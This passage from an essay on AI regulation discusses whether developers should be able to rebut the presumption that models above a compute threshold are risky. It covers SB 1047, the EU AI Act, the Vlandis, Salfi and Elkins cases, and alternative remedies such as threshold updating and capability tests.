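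The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the Chamber's objection and added that completely exempting some models made little sense when the bill was based on the assumption that advanced models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky. Once the exemption was removed, every developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks, regardless of test results. Critics had got rid of an exemption they saw as a trap, but it had also been the only way for an individual developer to avoid these requirements.

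### Whether the attempt is worth making

A developer will try to rebut a presumption only if the expected savings exceed the cost of trying. If complying with the duties costs $5 million and a rebuttal has a one in two chance of success, it is worth attempting only if it costs less than $2.5 million. If the duty is to publish a report that costs $50,000, a $100,000 rebuttal is not worth making even if it is certain to succeed. A right of rebuttal would therefore be worth very little to a small developer in California, whose duties are light, and much more to one that has to comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

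Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, argues that fees, audits and lawyers would keep small companies out of the market. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* replies that safety testing probably adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of a model that takes hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Both could be right, since the same test takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. If developers must pay for the test to rebut the presumption, a small company is the most likely to accept a false classification because it can't afford to contest it.

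Even a developer with good evidence needs somebody impartial to assess it. In the EU, the Commission decides on rebuttals, supervises the developers and can fine them. Its officials also have more reason to reject a rebuttal than to accept it. If they release a model from its duties and it later helps kill people, people will know whose decision it was, but few will notice a harmless model that they kept in the category. The courts can correct a bad decision, though a developer may have moved on to its next model by then. California's draft had the opposite bias, because developers judged their own models. Arnold and Bernardo mention third-party certification as another option, which would help only if the certifier had nothing to gain from a favourable answer.

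### Rules that allow no rebuttal

The American frontier statutes do not let developers rebut the presumption of risk, and for a short time in the 1970s the Supreme Court was hostile to rules that allowed no rebuttal. The leading case is *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973). Margaret Kline applied to the University of Connecticut from California in 1971, then married a lifelong Connecticut resident and moved there. She had a permanent home, a driving licence and a voter registration in the state. But state law classed married students as non-residents for their whole time at the university if their legal address was elsewhere when they applied, so she had to pay $625 for her second semester, while residents paid $175.

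The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated her right to due process. Connecticut claimed to be concerned with residence, its presumption was not always true, and it had other reasonable ways to find out where a student lived. Saving officials work was not a good enough reason to refuse to consider her evidence.

Taken literally, this reasoning threatened almost every law with a fixed number in it. A 17-year-old could have demanded the chance to prove he was mature enough to vote. The Court retreated two years later in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975). A widow had claimed Social Security benefits after her husband died less than six months into their marriage, but the law required nine months, to deter people from marrying the dying for their benefits. The Court upheld the rule without letting her prove that her marriage was genuine, because Congress could reasonably prefer a fixed period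 to an inquiry into each couple's motives.

In *Elkins v. Moreno* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court said that *Vlandis* now applied only when a state claimed to be concerned with some fact but refused to let people present evidence that clearly bore on it.

A challenge to the state compute thresholds on this ground would therefore probably fail. California defines a frontier model by its training compute, without declaring every such model dangerous. The legislature's worry about catastrophes would probably not entitle developers to a hearing, just as Congress's worry about sham marriages did not entitle Mrs Salfi to one. A statute that applied only to "dangerous models" but deemed every model above 10^26 FLOP dangerous would be easier to attack. Even then, the state could reply that *Vlandis* depended on having a reasonable way to establish the truth, such as checking a student's voter registration,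 and that no document shows so simply that a model is harmless.

*Vlandis* bears more on how a statute is drafted than on whether it is fair. A legislature can avoid *Vlandis* by removing the word "dangerous" from a definition, but a developer with a harmless model would still have just as much compliance work.

### Other ways to correct the errors

Legislators can also reduce the harm from misclassification without asking each developer to argue its case.

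| Remedy | Who has to act | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | The developer | The classification of one model | The cost of arguing; dangerous models below the threshold |
| Lighter duties | Legislators | The cost of every mistaken classification | The mistakes themselves; weaker protection from dangerous models |
| Regular updating | Legislators or officials | Mistakes about a whole class of models | Unusual models within the class |
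| Capability tests after the compute filter | The developer, with officials checking | The match between a model's abilities and its duties | The cost of testing; abilities that the tests miss |

Lighter duties seem the best remedy for developers that can least afford to dispute the presumption. If everyone above the threshold has to file only a short report, it hardly matters that some of their models are harmless. But a duty to secure a dangerous model's weights can't be very light without defeating its purpose.

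An advantage of updating the threshold is that one decision covers every developer. The Assembly committee that removed SB 1047's exemption accepted that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might be completely harmless. It wanted officials to be able to change the threshold from 2027, so that no company would have to prove this by itself. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. To prevent officials from extending a law too far, they suggest writing its purpose into the definition, for example by telling the regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk. They also want reviews at predictable intervals so that companies can plan.

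For expensive duties, making a capability test part of the ordinary process, as Transformer proposes, would be fairer than relying on rebuttal. A developer with a harmless model would not need to ask for an exception or hire lawyers to argue for one. Rebuttal would still be useful for models that the standard tests do not suit, such as a protein model that can also chat.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exempting a model if it has not materially contributed to a specific risk after months of use. This evidence would be easy to gather, but it would arrive late and be of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters. A model with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 95 per cent chance of causing none in its first six months. Records of smaller incidents and near misses would be more informative, but an exemption based on them should probably be temporary,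 since users may still discover new abilities.

### Being made to answer at all

All these remedies deal with mistakes about models. A fair and cheap rebuttal procedure would largely answer a developer who complains that the law has misclassified its harmless model. It would not answer a developer who thinks it wrong to have to explain itself when it has done no harm. To rebut the presumption, that developer would still have to tell officials how it built the model, hand over test results and persuade them that it deserves to be left alone.

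A right of rebuttal may even make things worse for that developer. California's statute requires a company to count its operations and publish its documents, but never to prove that its model is harmless. The EU Act requires that proof from a company that wants to leave the category, much as Britain's 1971 drugs law requires a defendant to prove his ignorance. If special duties did express blame, California's rule would at least spare the company from having to clear its name. If they don't, the remaining question is whether the risk is serious enough to justify asking for an explanation, and a company can reasonably argue that it wasn't even after winning its rebuttal.
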